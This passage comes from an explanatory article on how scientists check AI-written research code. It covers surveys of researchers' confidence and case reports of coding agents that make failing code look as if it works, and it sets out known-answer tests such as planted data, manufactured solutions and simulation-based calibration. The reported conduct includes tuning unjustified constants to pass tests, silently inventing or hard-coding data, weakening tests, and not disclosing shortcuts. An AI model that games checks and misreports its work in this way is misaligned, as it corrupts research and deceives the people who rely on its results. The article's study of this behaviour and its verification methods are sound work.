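O'Brien concludes that such failures are probably not rare, since three turned up among so few people. But the logs cannot give an error rate, because the interviewees chose which ones to share and nobody counted how much of the code was correct. In all three cases, people had given a 2024 chatbot a long piece of code or asked for several things at once. Current systems are much better at following such instructions, and coding agents usually edit particular lines instead of rewriting the whole script. Comparing the old and new files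 would have exposed the missing camera code, but it would not have told the second researcher which attention check suited her experiment.

### Asking the AI to explain its own code

Four of the interviewees used the AI's explanations to decide whether its code was right. One accepted a function partly because ChatGPT "gave a good paragraph about it". Another asked the AI what had changed in a new version of the code instead of looking through it.

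O'Brien calls this circular. An AI's explanation, like the tests it writes, may repeat a misunderstanding of the request. The explanation can also be right while the code is wrong. The comment "merge close bursts" accurately described what the researcher wanted, so anyone who relied on it would have thought the code did this. To avoid the circularity, the researcher has to compare the explanation with something else, such as the official documentation, but many interviewees used ChatGPT because they found the documentation hard to use.

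Some interviewees also thought of ChatGPT as a search engine, and one believed that it ranked sources as Google does and then summarised them. If it had worked that way, its explanation would have been a summary of someone else's work, and therefore better evidence. Today's assistants can often search the web and link to documentation, which helps if the researcher reads it.

Explanations can still be useful when they reveal an assumption. In the experiment by Gu and colleagues, participants often found errors faster when the AI stated how it had interpreted the data. In one task, the AI wrote that it assumed the column "2021" held each hotel's rank that year. The column held something else, and participants who read the assumption could check it against the description of the data.

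Another participant wanted to know how many different products customers had returned, but the AI counted units instead. The participant went through the original data by hand, using the AI's explanation and code to work out what the answer should be. The result matched that expectation, so the participant wrongly accepted it. A researcher would do better to write down the expected answer before reading the AI's explanation.

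### What confidence depends on

Most of O'Brien's interviewees were confident they could catch errors in AI-written code. The two exceptions O'Brien names were also the only two who described writing tests. One, a professor with 50 years of programming experience, assumed all code, including his own, was wrong until he had tested it. For comparison, O'Brien cites an experiment by Kabir and colleagues in which programmers overlooked the mistakes in ChatGPT's answers to programming questions about 39% of the time.

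The 2025 survey measured confidence more systematically. Respondents rated their ability to evaluate the output, their confidence that they could do the task without AI, and their confidence that the AI could do it. O'Brien and colleagues then compared these ratings with the checks respondents had reported.

People who reported more checks were hardly more confident in their evaluation (r = .05), and knowing which of the five most common checks they had used did not significantly improve predictions of their confidence. Evaluation confidence was more closely related to confidence in the AI (r = .33) and in doing the task alone (r = .30). Those two ratings were almost unrelated, so together they account for roughly 20% of the variance in evaluation confidence.

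It makes sense that people who could have written the code themselves feel better able to judge it. It is more worrying that people with more confidence in the AI also feel this way, because trusting a tool does not make anyone better at finding its mistakes. Some people may be trusting the AI instead of checking its code.

The lack of a relationship with checks is weaker evidence. The average evaluation rating was already above 4 out of 5, which left little room for more checking to raise it. The categories were also crude, since a glance at a table and a careful inspection counted as the same check. Nobody examined the code, so the confident people may have been right. Still, a colleague can infer little about how a scientist checked a script from the scientist's confidence in it. Asking what they compared the output with would be more useful.

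### The crossing point at four years

People's confidence in doing the task alone rose with programming experience (r = .28), but their confidence in the AI stayed about the same. On average, people with less than about 3.7 years of experience trusted the AI more than themselves on the task they described, and people with more experience trusted themselves more.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that beginners may use AI to attempt work they could not do alone, while experienced programmers use it to save time. If so, the people who most need to check the code are often the least able to, because a beginner may not be able to compare the AI's code with what they would have written, as an experienced programmer can.

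The figure of 3.7 years is only the point where the two average ratings meet, not a threshold at which individual programmers change. Experience explains only about 4% of the variation in the gap between the two ratings, so many beginners trusted themselves more than the AI and many veterans did the opposite. Nobody followed the same people over time. Respondents also chose a task for which they had used AI, and they probably would not have used it where they expected it to fail. This may be why confidence in the AI was about the same at every level of experience.

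### Feeling productive and accepting more code

AI users in the survey of 868 scientists also reported how productive the tool made them. The best single predictor of their answers was how many lines of AI-written code they typically accepted at once (r = .31), which accounted for about 10% of the differences between people. Some correlation was expected, because one of the productivity questions was whether the tool helped them produce more lines of code, but the correlation was still .28 without that question.

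People who made less use of testing, code review and version control (software that records every change to a program) also felt slightly more productive with AI, as did less experienced programmers. Beginners felt noticeably more productive than experienced programmers among people who used few of these practices, but experience made little difference among those who used many. The researchers suggest that people learn of faults in their code through tests and reviews, and that experienced programmers who don't use them may rely on their own critical habits instead.

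These relationships are weak. Experience and the use of these practices together explained only 4% of the differences in perceived productivity. Beginners may feel more productive because AI actually helps them more. Some people who accept hundreds of lines of AI-written code also rewrite much of it. The first version of the paper was titled *More code, less validation*, and its abstract raised concerns about the integrity of research code. The revised title and abstract are more cautious, which is appropriate because the survey did not measure whether anyone's code was correct.

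The analysis also leaves out people who had stopped using AI or never started, some of whom had strong doubts about checking its code. Of 210 such people who gave reasons, 40 mentioned accuracy and 41 said AI did not save them time. One said it takes longer to find out what is wrong with code somebody else wrote. Those who kept using AI may therefore be more trusting than scientists in general, or may have tasks that suit it better.

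### Researchers who use agents

Most of this evidence comes from people who copied code out of a chat window in 2024 or 2025. Some scientists have since moved to agents. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March 2026. Although 81% had used AI in their research, only 20% used a coding agent more than once a week. Agent use at that rate was 39% among economists and 6% in public health. Of those who used agents, 97% used AI to write data analysis code.

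Anthropic had offered participants access to its own agent, so the sample probably contains too many enthusiasts. The share of scientists who use agents may also have grown a lot since March. Doctoral students and postdocs were more than twice as likely as tenured professors to use agents regularly. The heaviest users are therefore often still learning to analyse data, though some professors may have students who do their programming.

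Anthropic's report does not cover how these researchers check the code. The Decoder describes eight scientific software projects in which agents shifted much of the work from writing code to verifying results, a change that Barnes also sees.

If an agent wrote the code, some of the checks researchers reported in 2025 would be more useful than others. Running the code, the most common check, would add very little, because the agent has usually run it already. Reading the code would take longer. Comparing the result with a known answer would be as informative as before, if the answer did not come from the agent.

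Agents can also run checks that few researchers did themselves, such as writing a set of tests or running the code on a small invented dataset. O'Brien and colleagues expect that scientists will increasingly have to judge an agent's choice of checks instead of choosing the checks themselves. They recommend that researchers observe scientists at work in future studies, because a scientist may look at a number and decide it is too high without leaving any trace of that judgment in the code or the chat log.

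## Case reports and audits: AI assistants that make failing research code appear to work

Coding agents handle most error messages themselves. This is harmless when they fix the underlying fault, but an agent can also remove an error message or a failed test without fixing the fault. The researcher then receives a program that runs and passes its tests, without the signs that something was wrong. Scientists have described this behavior in their own projects, and two research teams found it when they tested agents on whole research tasks.

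### How a failure disappears

The simplest way is to catch an error and ignore it. Suppose the script for the 200 patients has to load their laboratory results, and somebody has renamed the file. An agent might write this in Python:

```python
try:
    lab = pd.read_csv("lab_results.csv")
except Exception:
    lab = make_example_data(n_patients=200)
```

The first two lines try to read the file. If that fails for any reason, the last two make up laboratory values for 200 patients and the script continues. The table still has the right number of rows, the regression runs and the plots look normal.

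Programmers have good reasons to write code like this in other kinds of software. A shopping website should show a placeholder picture if a photograph fails to load, because a crash would be worse. An analysis script should stop if it can't read a file, and it would if it contained only the line that reads the file.

An agent can also multiply a result by a constant and adjust the constant until a test passes. It can weaken the test, for example by raising the permitted error from 1% to 10%, or replace the method the researcher asked for with a simpler one that runs. Scientists often fit constants to data, and some tests are too strict, so all of these changes can be legitimate, but they become a problem when the researcher doesn't know about them.

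For an IEEE Spectrum article, *AI Coding Assistants Are Getting Worse* (January 2026), Jamie Twiss asked several versions of ChatGPT to fix a script that failed because it used a column missing from the data. No change to the code could supply the column. Older models tended to point out the problem or add a check for it, while GPT-5 used the row numbers instead, so the script ran but produced meaningless values. Twiss recognised the failure because he had set an impossible task. However, one task is weak evidence for the claim in the article's title, and he had asked for code without commentary, which discouraged the models from explaining what was wrong.

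### The factor of 0.27

The most detailed case comes from cosmology. *Physics Is All You Need?* (Nguyen, 2026) describes how Nguyen supervised Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as it wrote CLAX-PT, a program of about 2,100 lines that predicts how galaxies cluster. The work took 12 days and 57 sessions. An established program, CLASS-PT, already did the same calculation, so Nguyen could have the agent test every function against known answers. The project's written rules also banned "fudge factors", which are constants that have no scientific justification but make a result agree with a test.

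Nguyen logged 15 issues. The agent solved ten alone and two with Nguyen's help, and the other three needed a physicist. Most of the ten were ordinary mistakes, such as numbers stored in the wrong order or a grid with the wrong spacing. A test showed a clear discrepancy, and the agent traced it by comparing intermediate results with those of CLASS-PT. For the two it solved with help, Nguyen noticed that some values were the wrong size, which the tests had missed because they compared only the shapes of curves.

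The program had to produce nine spectra, which are curves showing how strongly matter or galaxies cluster at different scales. Three were soon accurate to within 1%. The other six, which describe clustering as astronomers observe it, with distances distorted by the galaxies' own motion, had errors of 8% to 86%. The agent spent 33 sessions trying to fix them, but each adjustment improved one spectrum and made another worse.

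No adjustment could have worked, because the agent's design was wrong. Sound waves in the early universe made galaxies slightly more likely to be a certain distance apart, and later movements of matter have blurred this pattern. The design assumed that the blurring was equal in every direction. In the observed maps, the square of the blurring length is (1 + *f*)² times as large along the line of sight as across it, where *f* measures how fast cosmic structures grow.

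The agent had already found the part of CLASS-PT that handles this, but chose to copy a simpler part. Nguyen told it the design might be wrong and asked it to reconsider, without mentioning any physics. The agent defended the design and went on adjusting coefficients. When Nguyen explained that the blurring depends on direction, the agent rebuilt the calculation in one session. The errors fell to between 1% and 2%, with four of the six spectra below 1%.

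Two spectra still failed. The agent put a multiplier in front of one term in a formula, tried values from 0 to 1, and found that 0.27 brought all nine spectra within the 1% limit. Every test then passed, and the agent saved the change. It did not report a breach of the rule against fudge factors, because it treated the multiplier as a free parameter in an existing formula.

Nguyen asked what the 0.27 multiplier corresponded to in the theory, or whether the agent had copied it from CLASS-PT. The agent said it came from neither. Setting the multiplier to zero pushed the errors back above 1%, which showed that it was compensating for a fault elsewhere. One part of the calculation still assumed equal blurring in every direction. A three-line correction replaced the multiplier 50 minutes after it was introduced, and all nine spectra then passed without any tuned constant.

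### Why one set of conditions is not enough

With 0.27, the code passed tests at hundreds of points on nine curves, but all the tests assumed the same universe at the same moment in its history. To see why that is a weakness, suppose a program should calculate *x*² but instead calculates *kx*, where the agent can choose *k*. If every test uses *x* = 3, then *k* = 3 gives the correct answer, 9, however many times the test runs. At *x* = 4, the program returns 12 instead of 16.

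The factor of 0.27 was similarly a fixed number used in place of an effect that depends on *f*, so it would not match the correct adjustment in a universe where structures grow at a different rate. Cosmologists run such a program for many possible universes to see which one best fits the observed galaxies, so an error that varies from one universe to another could lead them to the wrong conclusion.

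According to the paper's abstract, tests at other parameter values helped catch what the main tests missed. But according to its main text, these tests existed from the start and did not catch the 0.27. This may be because the original error was only 1% to 2%, so an imperfect correction could have stayed under the 1% limit at nearby parameter values. More distant values or a tighter limit might have exposed it, provided the agent could not tune the constant to those tests too.

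Nguyen's count of issues is less exact than it looks. The ten issues counted as solved by the agent alone appear to include the introduction of the 0.27. The session transcripts had been deleted, so the record of who solved what depends partly on Nguyen's memory. Nguyen also concludes that good supervision mattered more than the model's ability, but this is only an opinion, based on one project with no comparison between models. The 0.27 episode is better documented, because the development log records both the change and its removal.

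### Wrong results with a convincing explanation

*False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026) describes a project whose lead researcher, unlike Nguyen, did not know the physics or have a trusted program for comparison. The researcher had studied electrical engineering, but not heat transfer or fluid mechanics. The project used AI assistants to simulate the growth of graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, from methane gas on copper foil in a furnace. The assistants were OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and later GPT-5.5, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

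When the researcher asked for the whole simulation at once, every attempt failed visibly. Building it in six stages worked much better, but the programs that ran had less obvious faults. In one, GPT set the speed of the incoming gas to 14.6 metres per second instead of 3.45. The check at that stage covered the pattern of the flow, which was right, and the wrong speed remained in the code for at least 13 more prompts. The correct speed follows from the amount of gas, its pressure and temperature, and the width of the tube, so a short hand calculation reveals the error.

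Both assistants also used an equation for methane's movement that ignored changes in the gas's density. Methane therefore seemed to disappear in the hot part of the furnace, just where a real reaction would consume it. The researchers tested for this error by switching off all the reactions. The amount of methane should then have been the same at both ends of the tube, but with the faulty equation it was not.

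In the last stage, Claude's simulation covered 98.5% of the copper with graphene in half a second, about 200 times too fast. The program ran, and its total mass balanced almost perfectly. When the researcher questioned the speed, Claude justified it by comparing the rate of the reaction with the movement of the gas. Claude answered further questions with more elaborate versions of the same argument. Checking each term by hand against published equations eventually revealed several faults across successive versions of the program, including an upside-down formula for gas density.

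This happened even though the researcher had given Claude explicit requirements from the scientific literature. Those requirements did reduce the number of prompts in the last stage, from 23 to 2 for GPT and from 11 to 4 for Claude.

These faults differ from the 0.27 because nothing suggests that the assistants introduced them to pass a check. They were mistakes, and in the last case the explanations delayed their discovery. The study followed only one beginner on one problem, and no independent reviewer classified the failures. Its most useful lesson may be that a beginner who can't win an argument with the assistant about physics can still test a simulation against numbers worked out separately, such as the expected time for graphene to cover the copper.

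### Output that the program never computed

An agent can also deliver the results without doing the calculation. In *PRBench*, Qiu, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave agents 30 published physics papers and asked them to reproduce the numerical results by writing the code from scratch. Physicists at Peking University had already reproduced each paper, providing reference results for comparison.

The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with the GPT-5.3-Codex model, scored 92% for delivering what the instructions asked for but only 21% for the accuracy of its data. No agent fully reproduced any of the papers. In several tasks, an agent wrote a plausible simulation, ran into errors or found it too slow, and then filled the output files with values from simple formulas, fitted curves or numbers typed into the code. The instructions had forbidden typing results into the code.

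One task was to simulate a system of interacting quantum particles. The agent's program contained most of the expected parts, but the code for one essential stage only repeated the preparation for that stage. The scripts that made the figures drew curves from a formula with preset constants instead of using the simulation. Some results were wrong by factors of ten or more. The files looked complete, so the graders recognized the deception only when they compared the data with the reference results and examined the code.

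In another task, an agent replaced a full model of the atomic nucleus with a much simpler equation. The results for the size of the nucleus and its total binding energy were reasonably accurate, but the energies of individual particles were wrong by 6 to 14 million electronvolts, when the permitted error was half a million. A physicist who checked only the size and total binding energy could easily have accepted the program.

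Even an expert may be unable to tell a false plot from a correct one by looking at it. In *Vibe physics*, Schwartz describes supervising Claude Opus 4.5 through a particle physics calculation. The first draft of the paper looked professional, but when Schwartz read it closely and questioned individual terms, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make plots agree. Later he asked for a plot with an uncertainty band. Claude left out one source of uncertainty because it seemed too large, then altered the curve to smooth it. The correct plot, which Schwartz obtained after many more checks, looked much like the false one.

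Schwartz also had GPT and Gemini check Claude's calculations. The models caught some of each other's mistakes, but in a few cases all three missed the same terms.

### The Carnegie Mellon audit

Some systems leave even less for a person to supervise, because they plan a study, write and run the code, and write the paper. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) of Carnegie Mellon University audited two of them, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They gave each system rows of coloured shapes, labelled "accept" or "reject" according to a hidden rule, and asked it to train a program to predict the labels.

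The researchers had secretly reversed a random 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data. A program that had learned the rule perfectly would score 80% or 70%, and a score far above that would mean something had gone wrong. The researchers ran each system 20 times.

The AI Scientist v2 exceeded the 70% limit in five runs and scored 100% in three of them. In those five runs, it had used only part of the supplied data or invented a new dataset, and the finished papers did not always mention this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs and disclosed it in neither paper. One of its two scores was 66%, below the limit, so readers could not have detected the problem from the score alone. The researchers found these problems by inspecting the code and logs. They had suspected that a system might look at the test answers, but neither system did.

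They then tested whether an AI reviewer could detect four kinds of problem in such projects, including undisclosed selection of favourable results. Half of the projects had the problem being tested for. The reviewer was right 51% of the time when it saw only the paper, which is about chance. With the code and the logs of the whole process, it was right 74% of the time, but it still wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. The researchers had inserted some of the problems themselves, and these may be easier or harder to find than problems that arise naturally.

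*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such agents, found that 83% release their code but only 38% release execution records and the random seeds needed to repeat a run. Without these records, an outsider may be unable to tell whether the published code produced the published number.

### Why agents do this

Training is a likely cause of this behavior. Developers train coding agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which an agent attempts a task, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high one. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) explains that the score for programming tasks typically comes from running tests on the final code. An agent can therefore get a high score by changing the tests or by writing code that fits only the tests it can see. If this happens often enough during training, the agent may learn to treat passing the tests as the goal.

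That mechanism is well understood, but nobody has shown that it caused the 0.27 or the invented physics data. Showing this would require training agents that differ only in their rewards and giving them the same scientific tasks.

Luo and colleagues have experimental evidence that the systems they audited favour good-looking results. They gave each system five candidate experiments and asked which was best. Then they reversed the candidates' scores on the test data, which should play no part in the choice, and left everything else the same. The AI Scientist v2 never chose the candidate that was worst on the other data before the reversal, but chose it 49% of the time afterwards. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%. This explains how such a system might select a misleading result to report. It does not show why the systems invented data. Where a reason was recorded in Agent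 Laboratory's logs, it was to save time.

Other explanations are more speculative. Qiu and colleagues suggest that agents gradually lose sight of their original instructions during long tasks. This could explain why the agents typed in results despite the ban, but the researchers did not test it, for instance by repeating the ban halfway through. The explanation also fits the CLAX-PT case poorly, since the agent there had an argument for why its constant was allowed. Schwartz's impression, from one long project, was that Claude tended to give him the answer he seemed to want.

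The agents usually took these shortcuts after an honest attempt had failed or become too slow. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) also found that on hard problems, leading coding agents tend to find the answer somewhere instead of working it out. A researcher should therefore be most suspicious of a test that suddenly passes after failing many times, and ask what changed.

NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, a report on a conference talk in which Shah presented the Carnegie Mellon findings, described them as misconduct. The paper is more careful, and found no evidence that the systems deliberately chose flattering measures of success. Invented data causes the same problem for a scientist whether or not it was invented deliberately.

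### How common it is

Case reports cannot show how often this happens, because people write about a project when something interesting happens in it, not when an agent loads the right file. The reports also include only the cases that somebody caught, and a constant like 0.27 might go unnoticed in a program without a supervising physicist. The first bias makes failures look more common than they are and the second makes them look less common, and we can't tell from the cases which is larger.

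The systematic studies give only limited evidence of how often this happens. Seven of the 40 runs in the Carnegie Mellon audit used invented or reduced datasets, but those runs covered only two systems from 2025 and one artificial task. Qiu and colleagues report fabrication in "several tasks" without giving a number, and they chose tasks that were very difficult for the agents.

A better approach is to set tasks that an agent cannot complete honestly. ImpossibleBench contains programming problems in which one of the visible tests requires a wrong answer. Every correct program fails that test, so an agent that passes every test has almost certainly broken the rules or fitted its code to the wrong answer. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) used these problems in experiments with 20,111 agents from six leading models. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*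 (2026) used similar tasks and also recorded whether the agent's report mentioned the contradiction. This is useful for science because a researcher can undo a shortcut that the agent has disclosed. But even a precise rate of shortcuts on impossible tasks would not give the rate in a laboratory, where most tasks are possible.

It is also unclear whether the newest models do this less. Developers have replaced all the models in these cases, some of them more than once. More capable agents should fail less often and so have fewer chances to present failing code as working. *Coding or Cheating?* shows that the behaviour had not disappeared by November 2026, but it doesn't rank the models or compare them with those of a year earlier. To settle the question, researchers would have to give old and new models the same scientific tasks, including some that none of them can complete, and count how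 often each reports that it failed.

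## Tests with a known answer: planted data, manufactured solutions and simulation-based calibration

Nguyen's agent could correct many of its own mistakes because an older program had already calculated the right answers. Most new research code has no such program to compare it with, but a scientist can often run it on a made-up problem whose answer is known in advance, which is called a known-answer test. The scientist doesn't have to read the code to do this, so it matters much less whether an agent has written 40 lines or 2,000.

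Planted data is suited to scripts that analyse data, manufactured solutions to programs that solve equations, and simulation-based calibration to Bayesian statistics. All three are methods of verification, so they do not test whether the analysis is appropriate for the scientific question.

### Planted data

To test code with planted data, a researcher simulates a dataset with a chosen effect, or with no effect, and checks whether the code's result matches. For the script that turned 200 patients into 800 rows, the researcher could simulate 100 treated and 100 untreated patients whose blood pressures come from the same normal distribution, with an average of 130 and a standard deviation of 15, so that the treatment has no effect. The researcher then adds a laboratory table with four rows per patient, runs the whole script, notes whether the p-value is below 0.05, and repeats this with 1,000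 new datasets.

At a significance threshold of 0.05, a correct script should find a significant effect in about 5% of the datasets. The faulty script finds one in about 33% of them, because its table contains every patient four times, which doubles the t statistic. When the treatment does nothing, the correct t varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1, and a result is significant if t is more than 1.96 from zero. The doubled t is that far from zero whenever the correct t is more than 0.98 from zero, which happens about 33% of the time.

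This difference is large enough to show up with 100 datasets. A correct script would usually give between 1 and 10 significant results, and the faulty one about 33. Smaller faults take more datasets to detect. If a mistake raised the rate from 5% to 7%, 100 datasets would be almost useless. With 1,000, the researcher would see about 70 significant results instead of 50, and chance alone often moves the count by only about 7. Computing time is rarely a problem for a short script. At one second per run, 1,000 runs take 17 minutes.

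The researcher could also plant a real effect, such as a 6-point fall in the treated patients, but would then have to check the confidence intervals as well as the estimate. The faulty script's estimates correctly average 6, but its 95% confidence intervals are half as wide as they should be and contain the true value only about 67% of the time.

### Where the planted data must enter

These tests work only if the simulated tables go through the join. Simulating a single table of 200 patients and giving it to the part of the script that compares the groups would miss the error, because that part was correct. The simulated laboratory table must also have several rows per patient. If a researcher forgot about the four visits and simulated one row per patient, the join would produce 200 rows and the faulty script would pass. The researcher therefore needs to know how the real data are arranged,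 even without understanding the code.

Scientists can rely less on memory by keeping the real files and shuffling the treatment labels among the patients before the join. Shuffling removes any real connection between treatment and blood pressure but keeps the four laboratory rows and any other oddities that nobody has thought of. The faulty script would again give a significant result about a third of the time.

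Shuffling also misses some errors. If the script reads missing blood pressures as 999, those false readings are equally likely to fall in either group, so the rate of significant results stays close to 5% and the script passes.

Geneticists plant data by inserting known mutations into real DNA sequences and checking whether a program finds them. *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues), a collection of eight case studies that OpenAI published in July 2026, describes how one group used a coding agent to build HelixForge, a faster tool for inserting mutations. The standard tool left a detectable trace in the sequences it edited, which could make a test too easy because a program might respond to the trace instead of the mutation.

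The HelixForge project also shows that a failed test doesn't always mean the code is wrong. A faulty check reported a false imbalance between the two strands of DNA, and the agent responded by changing the program.

Simulated data are also usually cleaner than real data. Another group in the collection used agents to rewrite quality-control software for genetic data and found that many unusual cases appeared only when they ran the new program on large, real datasets.

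### Manufactured solutions

Many simulations solve differential equations, which describe how a quantity changes over space or time. Mathematicians can write down exact solutions only for special cases. *Code-Verification Techniques for Hypersonic Reacting Flows in Thermochemical Nonequilibrium (2020)* notes that these cover a small part of what such programs have to do. To get around this, researchers using the method of manufactured solutions first choose a solution, then work out which problem it solves and give that problem to the program.

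Take a metal rod that is heated along its length while both ends stay at a temperature of zero. In suitable units, its steady temperature *u* at position *x* satisfies

−u″(x) = f(x) for x between 0 and 1, with u(0) = u(1) = 0.

Here *f*, the source term, is the heat supplied at each point, and u″ is the second derivative of the temperature. Suppose the researcher chooses u = sin(πx), which is zero at both ends. Differentiating it twice gives −π² sin(πx), so the source term must be f = π² sin(πx). The researcher gives the program this *f* and checks whether it returns sin(πx).

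A typical program divides the rod into steps of length *h* and calculates the temperature only at the points between them. It replaces the second derivative with a formula that uses the two neighbouring points:

(−u(x − h) + 2u(x) − u(x + h)) / h² = f(x).

Because this is an approximation, even a correct program gets slightly wrong temperatures. With *h* = 0.1 and a highest temperature of 1, the largest error is about 0.0083. A program with a small fault might have an error of similar size, so that figure alone isn't enough to show that the program is correct.

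It is more informative to see how the error shrinks as the steps get shorter. The formula above is second-order, meaning that its error is roughly proportional to h², so halving *h* should divide the error by four. If E(h) is the largest error with step *h*, the observed order is

p = log₂(E(h) / E(h/2)).

The table compares a correct program with one that has a counting mistake at the right-hand end of the rod. The faulty program sets the temperature to zero one step too early, for example at 0.9 instead of 1 when *h* is 0.1.

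| Step *h* | Largest error, correct program | Observed order | Largest error, faulty program | Observed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00827 | | 0.309 | |
| 0.05 | 0.00206 | 2.0 | 0.156 | 1.0 |
| 0.025 | 0.00051 | 2.0 | 0.078 | 1.0 |

The faulty program's error halves each time, so its observed order is 1 instead of 2. With ten steps, the mistake is obvious on a plot. With 1,000 steps, the largest error is about 0.003, nearly 4,000 times as large as the correct program's. An error of that size is too small to see on a plot, but the observed order is still 1.

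An agent would also find it hard to pass this test by tuning a constant, as Nguyen's agent did with the factor of 0.27. Suppose it multiplied the correct program's output by 0.9918, which removes the error at *h* = 0.1. The error would then grow as *h* decreases, to about 0.006 at *h* = 0.05 and 0.008 at *h* = 0.025, when it should shrink. An agent could still cheat by having the program return sin(πx) without solving anything, so the researcher should keep at least one solution the agent has not seen.

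### What manufactured solutions can and cannot find

In *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions*, a Sandia National Laboratories report, Salari and Knupp (2000) argue that the method can find any coding mistake that affects the order of accuracy. They included blind tests to show which kinds of mistake it does and doesn't expose. For example, a mistake that only slows the program doesn't change the order of accuracy.

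The chosen solution doesn't have to be realistic. Roache, in a paper with the same title, points out that verification is purely mathematical, so it doesn't matter whether anyone could heat a rod in the pattern of a sine wave. He also describes tests on progressively finer grids as remarkably sensitive.

But a convenient solution can hide mistakes. Because sin(πx) is symmetrical about the middle of the rod, a program that read the heat values in reverse order would pass. A program that always set the end temperatures to zero, whatever the user asked for, would also pass. The solution u = eˣ would expose both mistakes, because it is not symmetrical and its end temperatures are 1 and about 2.72. The paper on hypersonic flows recommends smooth solutions whose derivatives are generally not zero, and eˣ meets both conditions.

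A test also covers only the parts of the program that it uses. For instance, a test where every wall has a fixed temperature can't reveal a mistake in the code for insulated walls. *PittPack (2019)* describes a program that solves the three-dimensional version of the rod equation. Its developers measured the order of accuracy for five combinations of boundary conditions.

For the rod, the extra work is a line of calculus and a few runs. For complicated equations, the source term can fill pages, and Roache recommends using software to do the algebra. The program must also accept an added source term, which may mean changing its code. Finer grids can also require much more computation. Halving the step in all three dimensions gives eight times as many points, and sixteen times the work if the time step must be halved too.

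The researcher has to know which order to expect and decide how close the observed order must be. An observed order of 1.9 might mean that the steps are still too long or that something is slightly wrong. The steps can also be too short. *OpenSBLI (2016)* reports an anomaly in a test of a twelfth-order method, probably because the error had become as small as the computer's rounding error.

*OpenSBLI* describes software that generates solvers automatically from equations. The software doesn't use AI, but as with AI-written code, nobody writes the solvers by hand. Its developers checked the generated code with manufactured solutions. They tested six methods, from second to twelfth order, and concluded that the results gave them confidence in the code.

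An AI can do the algebra for the source term, but the researcher should make sure it starts from the equation in the scientific literature, not from the code. In the graphene project that Chiang and He described, the assistants used an equation that ignored changes in the gas's density. If the assistants had derived a source term from that equation, the program would have passed the test, because it solved the wrong equation correctly. Even the right equation may describe the world badly, and *Verification of BOUT++ by the Method of Manufactured Solutions (2016)*, which tests a program for simulating plasmas, states that code verification does not cover whether a model can explain experiments.

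### Simulation-based calibration

In Bayesian statistics, a researcher starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the possible values of an unknown quantity before anyone looks at the data. Combining the prior with the data gives a second distribution, the posterior. Suppose the prior for the effect of the blood-pressure treatment is a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. Given the data, the program might return 99 random draws from the posterior, most of them between −10 and −2.

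Nobody can calculate the exact posterior for most realistic models, so there is no answer to compare the draws with. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, set out a test that doesn't need one:

1. Draw a "true" effect from the prior, such as −7.
2. Simulate 200 patients for whom the treatment has that effect.
3. Run the program on the simulated patients and keep 99 draws from the posterior.
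4. Count how many of the draws are below −7. This count is the true value's rank, and it can be anything from 0 to 99.

If the program is correct, then for any given dataset the true value and the 99 draws all come from the same distribution, so the true value is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 numbers. After 1,000 repetitions, each of the 100 possible ranks should have come up about ten times.

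The researcher plots the ranks as a histogram, which should be roughly flat. Talts and colleagues found that about 20 simulations per bar works well, so 1,000 simulations allow about 50 bars. If the posterior is too narrow, the true value falls outside the draws too often and the histogram is U-shaped. If the posterior is too wide, the histogram has a hump in the middle. A slope means the estimates are too high or too low.

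If the join duplicated the patients in this analysis, the posterior would be about half as wide as it should be. More than 20% of the true values would fall below or above all 99 draws, instead of 2%. As with planted data, the fault would appear only if the simulated tables went through the join.

Planting one chosen effect in simulated data is a simpler test, but a single run can mislead. Talts and colleagues explain that correct code may appear to miss the true value if the simulated data happen to be unusual, and that code that greatly overstates the uncertainty may appear to find it.

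The main drawback is computing time. If one analysis takes a minute, 1,000 take about 17 hours on one processor, though a cluster can run many at once. Talts and colleagues needed at most a few hours on clusters for their examples. A laboratory whose model takes a day to fit may be able to run only a few simulations, but Talts and colleagues note that even a few can expose gross mistakes.

The test can also raise false alarms. Many Bayesian programs produce each draw by slightly changing the previous one, so neighbouring draws are similar. This can make the histogram U-shaped even if the code is correct. The usual solution is to keep only some of the draws, such as every tenth, which means running the program for longer.

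### A standard deviation mistaken for a precision

JAGS and Stan are two widely used programs for Bayesian analysis. Both specify a normal distribution with two numbers, the first of which is the mean. The second is the standard deviation in Stan, but in JAGS it is the precision, which is 1 divided by the square of the standard deviation. A standard deviation of 10 is a precision of 0.01, so the prior for the treatment effect is `normal(0, 10)` in Stan and `dnorm(0, 0.01)` in JAGS.

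Suppose a researcher asks an assistant to convert a JAGS model to Stan, and the assistant copies the numbers, writing `normal(0, 0.01)`. Stan accepts this, but the prior now has a standard deviation of 0.01, which puts almost all its probability on a treatment effect very close to zero. Even if the real patients' blood pressure fell by 6 points, the estimate would stay within a few hundredths of zero, and the researcher might report that the treatment doesn't work.

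Planting a fall of 6 points in the data would expose this mistake, but planting no effect would not, because an estimate of zero would then be correct. Simulation-based calibration would also expose it, as long as the simulated effects came from the intended prior, with a standard deviation of 10. Nearly all the simulated effects would be far from zero, while all the posterior draws would be very close to it. In more than 99% of simulations the true value would have a rank of 0 or 99, so the histogram of ranks would have an extreme U shape.

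Talts and colleagues tried a milder version. They simulated data with a prior standard deviation of 10 and fitted the model with a prior standard deviation of 1, and the histogram was clearly U-shaped. They say such mismatches are not uncommon. Their own paper contains a similar slip in a worked example, which gives 0.5 as the standard deviation of a posterior when 0.5 is its variance, the square of the standard deviation.

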